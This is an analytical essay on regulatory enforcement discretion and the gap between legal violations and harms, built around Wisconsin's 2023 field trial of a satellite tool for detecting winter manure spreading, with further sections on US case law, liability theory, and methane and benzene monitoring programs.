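# Monitoring tools, legal violations and harms: what research on enforcement discretion suggests for AI incident and liability rules

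## Violations, harms and enforcement discretion

Enforcement discretion is an authority's freedom to decide which violations within its powers to look for, pursue and punish. Agencies have traditionally had fairly few cases to choose from, because they learned about violations from inspections, complaints and companies' own reports. Monitoring tools such as satellites and water sensors detect events or conditions directly, so they give agencies more cases to consider, including some in which no rule was broken.

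In February and March 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources tried out a tool that detects manure on snowy fields in satellite images. Manure on frozen ground washes easily into streams and groundwater, so state law restricts winter spreading. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* that staff confirmed 64 cases of spreading, but only 11 clearly broke the law. In the others, the farm was too small for the ban to apply or the manure had apparently been spread before the ban began on February 1. The tool had correctly flagged an environmental risk in those cases, but the department had no rule to enforce.

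Something similar could happen with AI. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI developers to report certain kinds of incident, but people who monitor AI systems may find harms outside those categories. Authorities sometimes do not act on accurate alerts, for more than one reason, and how far the comparison holds depends partly on those reasons.

### Harms and violations

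A violation is conduct that breaks a rule in force. A harm is damage to people, property, rights or the environment. The two often overlap, since legislators write many rules to prevent harm, but either can occur without the other. In *The Character of Harms*, Malcolm Sparrow, who teaches regulators at Harvard's Kennedy School, describes cases that illustrate most of the four possible combinations (both, neither, or either one alone).

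Some conduct is both harmful and unlawful. Around two chains of lakes in central Florida, property owners were illegally filling in the shoreline and ripping out plants to make sandy beaches, which endangered the water. Lawful harm is harm from conduct that no rule in force forbids. Baby-walkers, for example, were legal in the early 1990s, when they were involved in roughly 25,000 emergency-department injuries a year in the United States, as infants rolled down stairs.

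When a train passes a red signal but stops in time, the violation hurts nobody. It is also a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Dutch authorities took these events seriously because a train had illegally passed a red signal before nearly every derailment or collision they analyzed. Many other harmless violations, such as submitting a form a day late, have no such link to accidents. Other acts are both lawful and harmless, such as spreading a sensible amount of manure on a growing crop in June, on a field where the rules allow it.

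In a short essay on risk control, Sparrow (2012) contrasts a "legal model" of regulation, which focuses on compliance, with an "expert model", which focuses on risks. An alert is worth having under the legal model if it leads to a violation, and under the expert model if it leads to a risk that somebody can reduce, whether through the law or by other means. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission followed the expert model on baby-walkers. It accepted that it could not justify a complete ban and pushed instead for a revised voluntary standard, under which manufacturers redesigned walkers to resist tipping over at the edge of a stair. By 2005 injuries had fallen to 2,600 a year. The fall was large, but some of it may have had other causes, because this is a before-and-after comparison.

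An agency without a rule can still ask for voluntary cooperation, but it can't compel anyone. In Florida, officials resolved 90 of the 94 shoreline violations through voluntary restoration after an outreach campaign, and needed enforcement action for the remaining four. If the filling had been lawful, officials could still have run the campaign, but they could not have taken enforcement action against those four owners.

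### Who decides what to pursue

When a monitoring tool detects an actual rule violation, someone still has to decide to act on it, and often several people have to decide in turn.

Agency leaders exercise discretion when they allocate money and staff, set up programs and choose where inspectors go. Sparrow notes in *The Regulatory Craft* that legislators sometimes grant this latitude on purpose. More often, it arises because mandates conflict, jurisdictions overlap, or the agency lacks the resources to do everything.

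Inspectors and field officers mostly work alone or in pairs, far from any supervisor. Sparrow calls it a myth that they enforce the law uniformly. The reasons he lists for overlooking violations range from respectable ones (no time, more important work, or too many violators and no sensible way to choose between them) to plainly corrupt ones, such as an offender's political connections or a car sticker acknowledging gifts to a police charity.

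In criminal cases, US agencies refer violations to the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring charges. An executive order of May 2025 told each agency to publish guidance on when it would make such referrals, and suggested weighing the harm or risk of harm that the violation caused, according to *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Dynamis LLP. Officials at different levels can disagree about a case. That same month, the Justice Department took a runner to trial over his route on Grand Teton, a mountain in Wyoming, despite disagreement within the government. Reason, an American magazine, reported the disagreement from emails that the runner's lawyers had obtained.

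There is a decent argument for enforcement discretion. In *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*, Sparrow (2020) quotes Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, two scholars of regulation, who observed that rules written centrally for very different businesses will catch conduct that they shouldn't, and who proposed letting officials overlook some violations as a remedy. But the same discretion leaves room for favoritism and spite, and Sparrow grants that officials can make a reasonable law oppressive by the way they apply it. Both sides accept that officials have this discretion, and Sparrow thinks regulators use it every day and more likely every hour.

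Discretion allows an official to leave a violation alone, but not to punish a lawful harm, however bad.

### Why US courts rarely intervene

Someone who learns of a violation, perhaps through a monitoring tool, might sue to make an agency act. In the United States, such suits against federal agencies usually fail, mainly because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).

The case began when prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argued that using the drugs for executions violated federal drug law because the FDA had approved them only for medical purposes. They asked the agency to add warnings to the labels, seize the drugs from state prisons, and recommend prosecuting people who knowingly supplied or bought them for executions. The FDA refused. The prisoners sued, and an appeals court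 ruled for them.

All nine Supreme Court justices sided with the FDA. Eight based their decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which people challenge federal agencies in court. The Act excludes from review any action "committed to agency discretion by law", which the Court took to mean cases where a judge would have no meaningful standard for assessing the agency's action. The Court then held that an agency's refusal to enforce presumptively falls into that category.

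The Court gave several reasons. An agency deciding whether to enforce has to consider whether a violation occurred, whether its resources would do more good elsewhere, whether it would win, and whether the action fits its wider policy. It knows more about these things than a court does. An agency that does nothing also uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, which courts most often step in to protect. When an agency does act, a judge has something definite to examine. Finally, a choice not to enforce resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which American law has long left to the executive.

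The presumption is rebuttable. Congress can take the choice away by statute, and the Court pointed to a labor law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a complaint about a union election and "shall" sue if the investigation finds probable cause. The federal drug law contained no such command about when to enforce.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but rejected nearly all of the majority's reasoning. He wrote that the majority had made up the presumption "out of whole cloth". He would have let courts review refusals to enforce like other agency decisions, while deferring to an agency that gave a sensible reason and showed no sign of abuse. He thought the FDA easily met that standard, since it had more pressing problems and the alleged violation affected about 200 people. The disagreement matters most when an agency has a bad reason or none, which courts would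 expose more often under Marshall's approach and which the majority leaves mainly to Congress.

### Discretion and lack of authority

An agency that does nothing about an event may be exercising discretion, or it may lack authority because no rule covers the event. The two look the same from outside. A rough test is whether the agency could act if it had unlimited money and enthusiasm. If so, its inaction is discretion; otherwise, it lacks authority. By this test, the Wisconsin department lacked authority over most of the manure it confirmed, and a bigger enforcement budget would not have let it act in those cases.

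*Heckler* shows how easily an agency can combine doubts about its jurisdiction with a choice not to enforce. The FDA's commissioner wrote to the prisoners that the agency's jurisdiction over drugs used in executions was generally unclear, and that even with clear jurisdiction it would decline to act, because it pursued this kind of case only when there was a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. The Supreme Court ruled on the second explanation and did not decide what it called the "thorny question" of jurisdiction. In a footnote, it said it was also not deciding the case of an agency that refuses to act solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction. Justice William Brennan listed that situation first among the questions the decision left open.

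A court may review an agency's claim that it has no power to act, but it will usually not review a choice to leave a violation alone. An agency's lawyers therefore have some reason to plead discretion as well, even when the real obstacle is the lack of a rule. The agency's public explanations may then be a poor guide to whether it lacked a rule or chose not to enforce one.

More staff, new priorities or a statutory duty to investigate can all change how an agency uses its discretion, but only a new or wider rule can give it authority it lacks. Some agencies can write such a rule themselves. They have no authority over the current event, but they can choose whether to propose a rule that would cover future ones. *Heckler* did not involve that kind of choice.

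### Three legal responses to harm

Law responds to harm through regulation, incident reporting and liability, and each has its own trigger.

Regulation sets a standard of conduct, and a breach of that standard triggers enforcement. An inspector can fail a restaurant for missing sprinklers even if it has never had a fire. Liability begins with a harm and makes whoever caused it pay the victim. Under negligence, the most common form of liability, the victim must also show that the injurer took too little care. Incident reporting begins with an event that meets a reporting threshold, the conditions under which the law requires someone to report it. Depending on how legislators draw the threshold, it may include near misses or exclude quite serious harms. Reporting gives the authority information, and the company's only offense, if any, may be failing to report.

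The standard comparison of liability with regulation comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, named four things that decide which works better:

- what private parties and the authority each know about the risk;
- whether the injurer could pay for the full harm;
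- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit altogether;
- administrative costs.

Knowledge can favor either liability or regulation. In a later dictionary entry, *liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell notes that liability draws on what victims know, which helps when they can see how the harm came about, and that regulation does better when finding out takes effort by the state. The second and third considerations weaken liability, because a firm has too little reason to be careful if it would go bankrupt before paying in full or if nobody can trace its pollution. In principle, a court can correct for the untraceable cases by raising damages. If injurers pay for only one harm in four, damages of four times the harm restore the incentive, provided the injurers can pay them.

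Liability has lower administrative costs than regulation, as an example in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates. Sprinklers cut a restaurant's long-term risk of fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so sprinklers reduce expected harm from $4,000 to $1,000, and this $3,000 benefit exceeds their $2,000 cost. If it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has sprinklers, a regulator who checks every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, and a restaurant with sprinklers has a 1% chance of one, so the expected cost is $5. Random inspections reduce this difference but don't eliminate it.

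The example assumes that courts make no mistakes and that every restaurant can pay, but Shavell says that in practice insolvency and trouble proving causation often make regulation preferable. The 1983 paper concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for substantial direct regulation, and a companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both together is generally best. Shavell also argues that a firm that satisfies the regulations should remain open to a negligence claim, because it would be too expensive for regulators to examine everything a court would. A firm may therefore owe damages for harm caused by conduct that breaks no regulation, even when the regulator can offer no remedy.

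A monitoring tool could reduce the $500 cost of a check. If it brought that cost down to $5, regulation would be as cheap to enforce as negligence in this example. But the tool would have to detect noncompliance. The Wisconsin tool detects manure, and somebody still had to find out whose it was and when it was spread.

### The violation share

The violation share measures how much of what a tool finds an enforcer can use. It is the number of violations divided by the number of confirmed detections, which are events that the tool flagged and a person verified as real. In Wisconsin, 11 of 64 confirmed detections were violations (17%), so staff worked through about six real events for each violation.

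The violation share counts only confirmed detections, which exclude false alarms, so it doesn't measure how accurate a tool's alerts are. A tool can have a violation share of 100% even if most of its alerts are false.

A low share can mean that the tool is poor for enforcement, perhaps because it can't detect what makes an event unlawful or because its operators aimed it at places where the rule seldom applies. It can also mean that the law is narrow and most of the harmful events fall outside it. Or the people under the rule may mostly obey it, so that the tool mainly detects other people's lawful conduct.

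The violation share alone cannot show whether the tool is picking up innocent activity, the law is narrow, or most farms comply. Suppose 10 of 100 confirmed detections are violations. If the other 90 did no damage, the tool is picking up a lot of innocent activity. If they did as much damage as the 10, the law is narrow. Either way, we learn little about compliance, because a farm that obeys a ban by spreading nothing produces no detection. Ten violations would mean poor compliance among 20 regulated farms but fairly good compliance among 2,000, and the violation share could be 10% in both cases. Judging compliance therefore also requires knowing how many farms are regulated.

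## The Wisconsin field trial of a satellite tool for detecting manure spreading

In early 2023, the Wisconsin department and the Environmental Law and Policy Center (ELPC), a Chicago-based advocacy group, checked the tool's detections during the same two months. ELPC sent volunteers to look at fields. Researchers at Stanford University's RegLab, who had built the tool, organized both trials and compared the results. The two organizations confirmed manure at similar rates, but afterward the department was doubtful about the tool, while ELPC wanted to keep using it.

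### Why Wisconsin restricts winter spreading

Manure is a good fertilizer when a growing crop can take up its nitrogen and phosphorus. In winter there is no crop, and frozen ground absorbs little, so rain or melting snow can wash the manure into lakes and streams. The nutrients cause algae to overgrow, which depletes the water's oxygen and can kill fish. Manure can also contaminate wells with bacteria, antibiotics and heavy metals.

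At least half of all runoff occurs on frozen ground, even though more rain and snow falls during the rest of the year, according to Discovery Farms' *Manure Applications on Frozen Snow Covered Ground* (2019), which draws on water measurements from Wisconsin farms. Runoff peaks in February and March and again in May and June. Manure spread on frozen or snow-covered soil during snowmelt can account for most of a year's nutrient losses, according to University of Wisconsin Extension's *High Risk Period for Manure Runoff*.

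State rules therefore treat February 1 to March 31 as a "high-risk runoff period". In those months, the rules, as published by the Wisconsin Legislature, bar large farms from spreading liquid manure on the surface of any field, except in emergencies that the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources approves. They bar spreading solid manure only where the ground is frozen or has at least an inch of snow. In January, large farms may generally still spread solid manure on frozen ground if they follow limits on slope, quantity and distance from water, according to the department's guide to the winter rules.

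The ban applies to concentrated animal feeding operations (CAFOs), the legal term for farms with 1,000 "animal units" or more. A thousand units is equivalent to 714 dairy cows or 2,500 pigs, according to the nonprofit news outlet Wisconsin Watch. Most farms are smaller. Rothbacher and colleagues cite a survey of satellite images from nine Wisconsin counties in which only 3% of the animal feeding operations had a large-farm permit.

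Federal law does little to fill the gap, because most farms fall outside the Clean Water Act, as the University of Illinois' *Local manure regulations can help reduce water pollution from dairy farms* notes. Some local governments have their own rules. Dane County, for instance, has a permit scheme for winter spreading, so spreading that the state ban allows could still break a county rule.

### How the tool detects manure

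Fresh manure on snow appears in satellite images as dark streaks. *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues, 2022) describes how the RegLab team trained a model to find them. The team bought satellite images of 330 large Wisconsin farms over three winters from the company Planet, at a resolution of about 3 meters per pixel. Students and staff drew boxes around anything that looked like spreading, with at least two people checking each image, and marked 1,813 instances at 96 locations. The team used these examples to adapt YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf model for locating objects in pictures. The adapted model draws a box around each suspected patch of manure and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1.

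On images held back from training, the model scored 0.94 out of 1 at detecting whether an image contained any spreading, but only 0.63 at picking out distinct events. The second task is harder because one patch of manure can stay visible across several images. The scores combine how many alerts are right with how many real cases the model catches. Both measure agreement with people who looked at the same satellite images, so they don't measure how often there was actually manure on the field.

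Other things look dark against snow too. During the 2023 trial the model flagged hedges, stands of trees, corn stubble and some newly installed solar panels.

### Two trials, two sets of detections

In February and March 2023 the team ran the model on new images about twice a week, weather permitting. The images covered a 6-kilometer box around each large farm and its outlying sites, because the team expected farmers would not haul manure much farther on winter roads.

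The department received only detections that had a confidence score above 0.5 and lay on a field where a large farm had permission to spread manure at other times of year. Central office staff looked at each image and threw out those that probably didn't show manure. Summer images of the same place helped a lot, because shrubs and buildings are easy to recognize without snow. Regional specialists then treated the remaining detections like complaints from the public. They visited fields, checked records and contacted farms, and as regulators they could ask a farmer directly about the manure.

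ELPC recruited 15 volunteers. Each time the team ran the model, it picked the five highest-scoring detections within 25 kilometers of each volunteer, whether or not a large farm had permission to use the field. The volunteers drove about 4,300 miles and spent 175 hours on site visits. They could look only from public roads. They reported whether they saw manure but could not tell which farm it came from, so the trial produced no violation share to compare with the department's.

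### From 40,995 images to 11 violations

The team collected 40,995 images over the two months. The table gives what each organization received and what it found.

| | Department | ELPC |
|---|---|---|
| Detections sent | 533 | 536 |
| Followed up in the field | 123 | 383 |
| Field visible from the road | not recorded | 284 |
| Manure confirmed | 64 | 93 |
| Violations | 11 | not assessed |

The department received 533 detections, equal to 1.3% of the images. After the desk check, staff followed up 23% of the detections, found manure in 52% of those cases, and judged 17% of the confirmed cases to be violations. About one detection in 50 was therefore judged a violation.

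ELPC's volunteers confirmed manure at about a third of the fields they could see. That is lower than the department's 52%, but the volunteers had no desk check to remove hedges beforehand. It is fairer to compare detections with similar confidence scores. Both organizations confirmed about 35% of detections scoring above 0.8 and fewer than 10% of those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6.

The team sent 57 detections to both organizations, but both followed up on only five, too few to add much. The two organizations agreed on four. In the fifth, the department confirmed manure on a field that ELPC's volunteer had found entirely covered in snow, perhaps because more snow had fallen between the two checks.

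Rothbacher and colleagues write that the tool reduced the work of reviewing images by 99.8%. Based on their counts, the reduction was 98.7%, since staff still had to review 533 of the 40,995 images. The team may have used the wrong count, because 99.8% would be correct if staff had needed to review only 64 images, the number of confirmed cases.

The paper also reports that the model was 77 times better at finding manure than choosing images at random. That figure is 40,995 divided by 533, which assumes that none of the images the model passed over contained manure. It would therefore have been 77 whether staff had confirmed 64 cases or six.

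The department's staff normally wait for complaints and would not have looked through all 40,995 images. Compared with that routine, the tool gave them 533 more images to check and 123 more cases to follow up. This helps to explain why it did not seem to save them work, despite the large saving calculated against reviewing every image.

The tool also missed some spreading. While driving around, ELPC's volunteers came across 34 other fields with manure. Fourteen were outside the search area, and 13 were inside it but the model had not detected them. When the team rechecked the images of those 13 fields, it could see manure in only one, so a better model would not have helped with most of them. Clouds or poor image quality often hid the manure in the others.

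### The confirmed events that broke no rule

Rothbacher and colleagues report that 53 of the confirmed events were not violations. Staff attributed 27 of these to spreading before February 1 and 23 to smaller farms, and found the other three lawful for other reasons. Manure spread in January can appear in a February image because it stays visible for some time or because snow covering it melts.

Staff relied partly on what farms told them, and a large farm had an obvious reason to say that the manure dated from January or belonged to a neighbor. The researchers could check the dates against earlier satellite images. Their supplement sorts the 27 supposedly early cases as follows:

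- 11 dated from before February;
- 7 dated from between January 30 and February 1;
- 5 dated from February;
- 4 were unclear.

The paper counts the first two groups, 18 cases, as support for the farms' accounts. This is slightly generous, because the ban begins on February 1 and some of the seven borderline cases could have been a day late. The five February cases are harder to reconcile with those accounts. If large farms were responsible for all five and had no exemption, the violation share would rise from 17% to 25%. Counting the seven borderline cases and the four unclear ones as violations too would raise it to 42%. Even under that extreme assumption, most of the confirmed events would have been lawful.

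Satellite images can't show whether the other 23 events came from smaller farms. Specialists told the researchers they had contacted the smaller farms to confirm this. One specialist had found solid manure in an area where the only large farm produced liquid manure, which ruled that farm out. These details are persuasive, but they come from the staff whose judgments are in question, and the researchers interviewed only three specialists.

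The researchers considered whether staff might have undercounted violations to stay on good terms with farms or to avoid paperwork. They thought it unlikely, partly because both organizations had confirmed manure at similar rates. But a lenient official could confirm that manure was present and still accept a doubtful explanation of where it came from. The date check is better evidence, though it covers only one of the two main excuses.

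Wisconsin Watch, which obtained a spreadsheet of the department's results through a public records request, gives somewhat different counts. It reports 582 detections, 121 investigations, and 30 cases of spreading in the restricted months of February and March, of which nine (30%) were violations. The paper's figures also give 30% (11 of 37), excluding the 27 earlier cases.

The news report mentions 22 more cases in which staff did not determine whether anyone had broken the law. This category does not appear in the paper, which is another reason to treat the 17% as approximate. Readers can start tracing the difference with Stanford RegLab's *Land application field trial data* (2024), which contains both organizations' responses.

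### Why 11 violations disappointed the department

Department staff told the researchers that complaints lead them to one or two winter violations in a typical year. Ben Uvaas, an official who helped oversee large farms' compliance at the time, told Wisconsin Watch that the usual number was two or three, so 11 was a big increase by either estimate.

But staff had followed up 123 cases to find them, or about 11 for every violation, and Uvaas concluded, "I just don't think the juice is worth the squeeze". Uvaas was also not surprised that staff found more violations than usual, given how much time they had spent looking. That is a fair objection to crediting the tool with the whole increase, because the trial had no comparison group in which staff spent the same hours on, say, unannounced visits to large farms.

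Staff told the researchers that they doubted the tool was worth adopting unless it could better separate violations from lawful spreading. Software could do part of this by comparing successive images and excluding manure that was already there in January. If it had excluded all 27 of those cases, staff would have found 11 violations among 37 confirmed events.

Farm size is much harder to determine from satellite images, because manure from a farm with 700 cows looks the same as manure from a farm with 800. The researchers found almost no difference in confidence scores between violations and lawful events. The boxes around the violations were about twice as large on average, but there were too few violations to conclude anything from that. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore have left staff with fewer hedges to check, but it would not have increased the share of spreading events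 that were violations.

Department staff also worried about how farms would react to enforcement by satellite and AI, because the department depends on farmers' cooperation. Uvaas found it "very difficult and time-consuming" to convince people that the department was not flying satellites or drones over their land.

The farmers who spoke to Wisconsin Watch were less hostile than this might suggest. Mark Zinke, whose farm had spread about 56 tons of bedding and manure on a frozen alfalfa field, laughed about being caught. Don Weiss felt that the images invaded his privacy but accepted that the state needed to monitor farms. Several farmers objected more to the rule than to the tool, because smaller farms were exempt. One of them, Brad Krueger, milks about 770 cows, slightly more than the 714 at which the ban begins to apply.

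The follow-up calls started conversations with large farms about the winter rules, and department staff suggested that repeating the trial every three to five years could be worthwhile for that reason. Uvaas said the trial had also shown a need to clarify the rules on frozen manure.

### Why ELPC was pleased

ELPC wanted to know how much manure was ending up on snow, so a lawful event was as informative as a violation. Katie Garvey, one of its attorneys, told Wisconsin Watch that "the water doesn't know or care where the poo came from". The group could cite each confirmed detection when arguing for wider rules, and it could pass on suspected violations as complaints.

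ELPC had advised the RegLab team on what spreading looks like and helped test an early version of the tool in 2022, so it was not a neutral judge. Its workload was also different, because volunteers did the driving and did not have to work out who was responsible for the manure. ELPC might have been less enthusiastic if it had needed to identify the farm in all 93 cases.

Rothbacher and colleagues call the difference between the two organizations the "regulatory Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same event. The name fits only loosely, because the department and ELPC largely agreed about what was on the fields but disagreed about how much it mattered to them. This is to be expected, since the department was looking for violations and ELPC, an advocacy group, was looking for environmental risks. The evidence about each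 side's opinion is also fairly limited, consisting of a debriefing session and three interviews at the department, and group meetings with ELPC's volunteers.

The researchers suggest that ELPC check detections in the field and send the department only confirmed, risky cases. This would save staff much work, but many of those cases would still involve lawful spreading. It would also put the burden of checking on people who may not want it. Garvey called it "unfortunate" that the department would not use the tool itself, and said that monitoring polluters should never have been the public's responsibility.

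Uvaas expected outsiders to do it anyway, and feared that cheap satellite images could bring the department thousands of complaints. ELPC has continued to look for winter spreading in overhead images. In October, Sayers (2026) reported in *This Tech Used In Your Phone Is Busting Farmers For Spreading Manure* that ELPC was using Google Earth.

### Authority and discretion in the department's reaction

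The department was disappointed partly because it lacked authority over most of the 64 confirmed events, of which 53 were lawful under the state ban and 11 were violations. But its decision not to adopt the tool was a matter of discretion. It was free to keep using the tool to find violations by large farms, and a bigger budget would have made that easier. Uvaas judged that the staff time was not worth it, and other staff wanted to balance enforcement against farmers' trust.

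The lack of authority also affected how the department used its discretion, because each violation took more staff time to find. If the ban had also covered smaller farms, and all 23 events from those farms had broken it, the same 123 follow-ups would have found 34 violations, or one for every three or four cases instead of one for every 11. Uvaas might have thought that worth the effort. But a wider ban would also have brought the department into conflict with many more farms, and its staff were already worried about trust. An official's decision that a tool is not worth the staff time is discretionary, but a narrow rule may be part of the reason for it.

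### How the trial changed the reading of earlier findings

A year before the trial, the RegLab team had taken a much harsher view of what its model was detecting. Chugg and colleagues estimated how many times manure was spread near the 330 large farms in February and March 2022. They grouped the model's results by confidence score, checked a sample from each group by eye, and scaled up to an estimate of 951 events, with a range of 700 to 1,203.

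That range is a 68% confidence interval. The more common 95% interval would run from roughly 460 to 1,440. The team searched only within about 500 meters of each farm, so it regarded the total as a lower bound.

The model's weekly detections over three earlier winters did not fall in February and March, when the ban applies. The team also looked for the farms' annual spreading reports for a sample of more than 30 events. It found reports for 13 of them, and only four of those reports mentioned the event.

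The team thought the department might be granting so many exemptions that the ban had little effect, or that many large farms might be violating their permits. It concluded that in either case, "laxness of enforcement and monitoring" had led to widespread winter spreading.

Both explanations assume that manure near a large farm in February came from that farm, in that month. According to the department's staff, this was wrong for 50 of the 64 events confirmed in the field trial, which involved either a smaller farm or manure from before February. This also weakens the supporting evidence from 2022, because a large farm has no reason to report its neighbor's manure, and a ban that covers only large farms would not stop smaller ones from spreading in February.

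It is hard to say how far the 2022 estimate should come down. If 17% of the 951 events were violations, there would have been about 160 that winter, still far more than complaints reveal. That calculation is crude, and the true share could be higher because the 2022 search stayed much closer to the large farms' barns, where the manure was more likely to be theirs.

The total may also be too high. In 2022, people checking images judged 61% of the model's most confident events to be real, but in 2023 the two organizations confirmed about 35% of detections with scores above 0.8. The wider search area in 2023 could explain some of that gap, because it included more trees and hedges.

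Uvaas thinks unreported winter spreading is far less common than the 2022 paper suggested. Nicolas Rothbacher, who worked on both papers, told Wisconsin Watch that the estimate was "not super concrete" but maintained that there was more spreading than the state would probably like, given the environmental risk. That claim is more modest than the 2022 one. Lawful spreading can be evidence of environmental risk, but it is poor evidence that a regulator is failing to enforce the law.

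The department's monitoring may still have been weak, however. During the trial, staff found several times the usual number of violations even though they checked only the stronger detections, and only on fields that large farms had permission to use. Wisconsin also had less snow than usual that winter, and the model needs snow for contrast. Other violations probably went undetected, though one winter in one state is not enough to estimate how many.

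Stricter enforcement would have dealt with only part of the manure, and something similar may be true of farm pollution in Wisconsin more generally. *Most Wisconsin farms meet state runoff standards* (Redman, 2026) describes a report by state and local agencies which estimated that 68% of cropland fields and 74% of livestock operations meet the state's runoff standards. Yet the water is still polluted. Some of that pollution presumably comes from the fields and farms that fall short, but the percentages alone don't show how much.

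## How legal thresholds leave harms outside the law

After confirming that an event happened, an official has to check that it meets every condition in a rule before treating it as a violation. Environmental rules usually have several conditions, covering who acted, when, how much they released or destroyed, whether a permit allowed it, and whether someone measured it by a method that is valid under the rule. In Wisconsin, most of the confirmed manure spreading did not meet the conditions on farm size or date.

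Several broad conditions can together exclude most events. If a hypothetical rule has five independent conditions, and 80% of confirmed detections meet each one, only 33% (0.8 to the fifth power) meet all five. Real conditions often overlap, so the true figure would differ, but a tool can have a low violation share even when no single condition is especially narrow.

The measurement condition differs from the other four. Spreading by a small farm was lawful in Wisconsin, and better evidence would not have changed that. But a factory that exceeds its limit breaks the law even if the only reading comes from an instrument the rule doesn't recognize. The official then lacks proof of the violation, but may be able to get it by sending someone with the right equipment before the release stops.

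### The US super-emitter program

Methane is the second-biggest cause of climate change after carbon dioxide, and satellites can now detect large leaks of it from individual oil and gas sites. In March 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule that included a "super-emitter" program for such leaks. *Remote Sensing as a Supplement to Emissions Monitoring and Quantification*, a guide for companies by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that outside groups certified by EPA would use EPA-approved remote-sensing technology and notify the agency of any release of 100 kilograms of methane an hour or more. The site's owner would then have to investigate and, if necessary, fix the problem, but the release would not automatically be a violation.

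The program covered only oil and gas. *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*, a comment by the climate nonprofit Spark Climate Solutions, points out that methane also escapes from farms, landfills and wastewater. A landfill plume of 100 kilograms an hour would have done the same damage to the climate as an oil and gas plume of that size, but the program did not require anyone to investigate it.

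The threshold of 100 kilograms an hour applied to the rate of release, regardless of how long the release lasted. A leak of 100 kilograms an hour that stops after a day meets the threshold but emits only 2.4 tonnes, while a leak of 90 kilograms an hour that lasts a year emits about 790 tonnes and never meets it. An operator might still find the slower leak through the routine leak inspections required elsewhere in the rule. Many methane sources also emit in bursts, so whether a satellite measures a leak as meeting the threshold can depend on when it passes over.

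The program also set strict conditions on method. A university with a clear image of a huge leak could not have triggered the duty to investigate unless EPA had certified the university and approved its instrument. These conditions protect operators from having to investigate bad data, but they also deny legal effect to good data that lacks EPA's approval. In August 2023, before the program existed, an instrument on the International Space Station observed a methane plume over a compressor station. Carbon Mapper, a nonprofit, publicized the plume in November, and the company reported the release to state regulators in December, days after a Bloomberg journalist asked about it.

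The program has not taken effect. EPA postponed it to January 22, 2027, and does not have to act on applications to approve detection technology until then, according to *EPA extends deadlines for emissions reduction rules*, a summary by the consultancy Trihydro. On October 27, 2026, the agency proposed abolishing the program. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), EPA cites legal concerns, questions whether the program is necessary, and argues that operators already have other ways to learn promptly about large leaks. The public can comment until December 18, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026).

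The savings from ending the program are hard to isolate. Reuters' *US will rescind policy targeting oil and gas industry methane leaks* (2026) puts them at $45 billion a year, but the fact sheet gives $45 billion as the savings from the entire proposal, which would also relax several other requirements, and does not call the figure annual. Because of the delay, there is also no American record of how many alerts the program would have produced or how operators would have responded.

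### Responses to the UN's methane alerts

The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System, launched in 2023, provides a similar service worldwide and has no legal force of its own. It uses satellite data, AI and human experts to find major leaks, and notifies governments and companies free of charge. In an announcement published by Bloomberg Philanthropies, which helps fund the system, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said it had sent more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries by mid-2026.

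Most recipients of the methane alerts do not respond. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, the International Energy Agency's guide for governments, puts the response rate for 2025 at around 12%. UN News' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) gives 13%. Both figures count any response, so the share of alerts that led to a repair could be lower. By November 2026 the UN had confirmed that operators or governments had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). Dividing 46 by the 5,000 alerts would understate the share of leaking sites dealt with, because one site can generate many alerts.

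The response rate also varies greatly between countries. UN News reports that 10 countries already meet the UN's 2030 target of dealing with 80% of major leaks. If those 10 respond to at least 80% of their alerts and the global rate is 13%, they received at most about a sixth of all alerts, and most alerts went to countries that seldom respond.

The IEA urges governments to give the officials who receive alerts clear legal authority to make operators respond, provide information and fix leaks, along with enough resources to follow up. This advice suggests that alerts go unanswered because officials lack authority or resources. The published response rates don't separate these two causes, so they can't show how much a new law would help in a particular country.

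The guide proposes that governments deal with the largest and most persistent leaks within 30 days and the others within 60 or 90 days. This timetable is voluntary for governments and does not oblige any operator to stop a leak.

### Benzene at refinery fences

A rule that EPA adopted in 2015 requires American oil refineries to measure benzene, which causes cancer, around their boundaries. Refineries place small sampling tubes along the fence and replace them every two weeks. For each period, they subtract the lowest reading from the highest, which roughly removes benzene that has blown in from elsewhere, and then average these differences over a year. If the average exceeds the "action level" of 9 micrograms per cubic meter, the refinery must start looking for the cause within five days, and finish its analysis and take initial corrective action within 45 days.

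A refinery can exceed the action level without breaking the rule, as long as it investigates and takes the corrective steps. Regulators can therefore enforce the rule without proving which tank or valve leaked, and refineries have less reason to dispute every reading. But people next to a compliant refinery can breathe benzene above the action level for a long time.

The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, reviewed the 2019 data and found that ten of more than 100 refineries had exceeded the level. All ten had to investigate, a much stronger response than the UN's methane alerts get. But investigating did not reliably lower benzene levels. EPA's inspector general reported in 2023 that most of the refineries it reviewed kept exceeding the level for months after they first did so, and recommended that EPA explain to state regulators what would count as a violation.

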